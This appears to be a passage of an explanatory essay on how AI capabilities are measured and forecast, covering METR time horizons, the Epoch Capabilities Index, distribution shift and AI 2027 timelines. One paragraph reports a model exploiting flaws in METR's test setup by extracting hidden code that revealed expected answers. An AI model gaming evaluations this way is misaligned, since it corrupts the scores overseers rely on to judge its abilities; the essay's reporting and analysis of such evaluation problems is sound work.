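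Horizons this long are hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added longer and more open-ended tasks for Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

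Some of the new tasks require judgment that no program can score. In one, models designed tests of AI, which METR's researchers then assessed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Such ratings can't show whether models' judgment is improving as fast as their programming, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

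ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates of individual models' horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

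*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that time horizons can double at a steady rate even if ability doesn't improve steadily.

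Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test setup more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

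A new model usually does better than its predecessor on many benchmarks. Some skills, such as following instructions and noticing mistakes, help almost everywhere, and developers also train each model on many kinds of task. The same tasks also tend to be hard for different models. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the average correlation between different models' success across tasks was about 0.73. That figure is high partly because the tasks ranged in length from seconds to hours. On CoworkerBench's working days, the correlation was only 0.37.

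The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this shared pattern. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D, it expects a score of

σ(a × (C − D))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a is 0.1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 170 should score 88%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170, the same two models should score 12% and 50%. Epoch AI looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores.

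The formula closely resembles METR's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI bases it on the models' scores. The index can therefore rank models, but it doesn't measure how much work they can do.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to The Epoch Brief of November 11. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

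A single combined score can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier comparison, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. When Epoch AI used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

The trend is harder to interpret than the ranking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and math, where answers are easy to check by program. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps. For example, nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170. This doesn't prevent us from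 ranking models, but a claim that real ability is growing exponentially requires a scale with equal steps.

High correlations with the index can also be misleading. Newer models tend to score higher on most tests, so almost any two measures of AI will correlate strongly across several years of models. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 12, those with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Within a single school class, foot size is only weakly related to reading. CoworkerBench's correlation of 0.93 with the index may be high partly because newer models score higher on both.

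### When higher accuracy on one dataset fails to carry over

Researchers call it "accuracy on the line" when models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on data from new conditions. If you plot one accuracy against the other, the models fall roughly on a line. In the ImageNet retests, for example, scores fell but the ranking held.

Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo studied when this pattern fails. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarizes their work with the example of a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the sick patients in the data had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model can score well by detecting the tube, but it may then miss undiagnosed patients.

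Suppose the test data contain 100 sick patients, 80 of whom have a tube, and a new clinic has 100 sick patients, none of whom have one. Model A relies only on the lungs and detects 75% of cases in both groups. Model B detects every case with a tube but only 40% of those without one.

| | Found in the test data | Found in the new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 75 |
| Model B | 88 | 40 |

The test would lead the clinic to choose the worse model. More data from the same hospital wouldn't help, because the tube would remain a useful clue there.

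Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that many datasets meant to test models under new conditions contain no misleading clue of this kind, so accuracy carries over and models look more robust than they are. They found this pattern in several image datasets from two widely used collections. They also found misleading clues in a dataset of two million online comments, so the problem isn't limited to images. They recommend using datasets on which accuracy does not carry over automatically, and they warn that averages across datasets can hide important exceptions.

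Something similar could happen with agents. If every test task comes with a complete description, an agent can do well by acting as if it has all the facts, but it will then do worse with customers who leave some out. The chest tube is also there because of something a person did earlier, like the tidy files that experts selected for WorkWorlds. But this work doesn't show that rankings usually change in real use, and its evidence comes from narrower systems than today's agents. If all models depend on the same clue to the same extent, they may all do worse without it and still keep their order.

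### How forecasters add time for the gap

Forecasters have to decide how much benchmark progress means for real work. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI surpasses people within a few years. The project has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

In the timelines forecast behind the scenario, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and colleagues (2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers, only faster and more cheaply. Their "benchmarks and gaps" model started with the date when agents would reach a top score on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that take a person eight hours each. It then added time for what RE-Bench leaves out, such as much longer projects, very large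 codebases and several projects at once. They also assumed that AI would speed up research in the meantime, which made the estimated date earlier.

One gap was the ability to work without being given feedback. On a benchmark, an agent can often run a test to see whether it is making progress, but a real project may start with only a vague goal. Lifland's central estimate for closing this gap was six months, with an 80% range from less than one month to almost four years. Lifland thought that agents able to do long tasks with feedback might soon manage without it, but had also seen agents improve faster on easily checked tasks than in real-world usefulness. The model's central estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2028 using Lifland's inputs and 2027 using Jurkovic's.

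Later results show how much agents can do when they are given feedback. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its code. They get the documentation and can check their results against the original program as often as they like. Agents rebuilt a program with about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks. The models in METR's update did much worse at designing a useful test of AI, a task with no original to check against. But the two tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the feedback gap in months.

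Critics of the forecast focused on the shape of its curves. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take at most 50 months (5 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite within about four years. The blogger titotal (2025) pointed out that this happens almost regardless of how short the starting horizon is, so the data have little influence on the predicted date.

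Progress also fell behind the scenario at first. Commenters in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks, while the scenario's steepest curve reached four-hour tasks by the end of that year. At the end of 2025, the project replaced the forecast with its AI Futures Model, which predicted that programming would be automated a few years later than the old forecast had.

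Since then, the index has risen faster again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and considers this several months ahead of the scenario.

### The same forecast against real research tasks

The scenario looks far too optimistic when compared with agents' results on the work AI companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes results on tasks from the company's staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models.

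Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used index scores to estimate the task length at which the companies' models should succeed 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal results and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model available in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the request lacks an essential fact, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to complete 80% overall. Under METR's formula, if the 80% horizon for possible tasks is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the agent reaches 94% only on tasks five times shorter than the 80% horizon. The impossible tasks would therefore cut the measured 80%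 horizon to a fifth. That would explain only part of a 33-fold gap, and an employee could often fix such a request by asking a question.

A large ratio can also mean a moderate delay. The table shows how long horizons on real tasks lag behind those on benchmarks, assuming both double at the same rate.

| Real horizon is shorter by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
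|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 47 months |

Naam disputes the assumption behind the table. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, which would mean the delay is getting longer. But this evidence covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

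### A delay or separate skills?

One view is that AI models get better at dealing with feedback and other people as their general capability rises, so today's gap should mostly close as models improve. CoworkerBench's overall correlation with the index, the similar trends on messy tasks and the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores all support this view. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, holds a moderate version of it. He points out that programming agents are useful for many tasks that don't obviously resemble any benchmark, though he suspects that developers train on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. He also thinks people expect too much of individual benchmarks. He argues that even a top score on GDPval would mean that AI changes office work rather than replacing office workers.

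Adamczewski, his colleague, is less confident. In 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer half the questions on GPQA, a very hard science benchmark, to affect the economy much more than it did. He suspects that some of the complexity of long real-world tasks may be inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. If so, high scores on each new benchmark will again be followed by smaller economic effects than people expected, even though models keep improving.

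On the other view, some of what matters is a separate skill or depends on the setting, so testing the model alone can't measure it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two clinics that use the same model. Only one has added software that makes the model ask questions before it gives advice, as some of the SymptomAI chatbots did, so no score for the model alone can describe how it behaves in both clinics.

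Even if that argument is right, a better model could still do better in both clinics. Their experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that the setting can affect models differently. They compared three leading models under four sets of instructions, in 180 conversations. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised one model's score for this to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. None of the 16 benchmarks they reviewed scores whether an answer helps the user check it, so existing scores would probably not have predicted the difference.

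Others who hold this view want to test people and AI together. *AI evaluation with humans* criticizes the habit of comparing an AI working alone with a person working alone, which treats replacing the person as the goal. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond static AI evaluations*, call for tests of how people use a model and how it affects them. Angela Aristidou, a management researcher at University College London, argues that the human-AI team should be tested over time in its workplace, because people adapt to the system and change how they divide the work.

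Both views can be right about different parts of the gap. The delay view fits the evidence on finishing work better than the evidence on keeping confidences. Stronger models clearly complete more work, but their ability to keep confidences followed the index only weakly. Training can improve how a model handles split requests without improving its answers to single questions, which suggests that the two skills are at least partly separate. When a patient never mentions an important symptom, the result depends on the patient and the product as well as the model.

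### Data that would tell the two views apart

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to the experiment needed. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

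Because everyone used AI, the pilot may avoid the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. But two models and one task with a measurable result are too few to show a pattern. With ten models of similar age and tasks that depend on other people, researchers could check whether models' scores when working alone predict which teams do best. If the delay view is right, those scores should predict most of the differences between teams, and team results should trail benchmark results by about the same number of months for each new model. A growing delay would count against this view.

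If a separate skill matters, some models should do better or worse than their index scores predict, and should do so again on new tasks that need the same skill. If the setting matters, the models' ranking should change when researchers give them different instructions or have them work with different people. Researchers would have to test each combination of model and setting several times, because chance alone can change the ranking of similar models.

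As a simpler check, Burnham proposes keeping two very different benchmarks secret, such as one on routine office work and one on new video games, and seeing whether models improve on both at the same time. He notes that the check would be weaker if a developer happened to buy training tasks that resemble one of them.

None of these tests would show how a team changes as its members get used to the system. To measure that, researchers would have to follow teams for months, upgrading the model for some and keeping it fixed for the rest. If only the upgraded teams improve, the model is probably responsible. If the teams with the fixed model improve just as much, their members have learned something that no test of the model could have measured.
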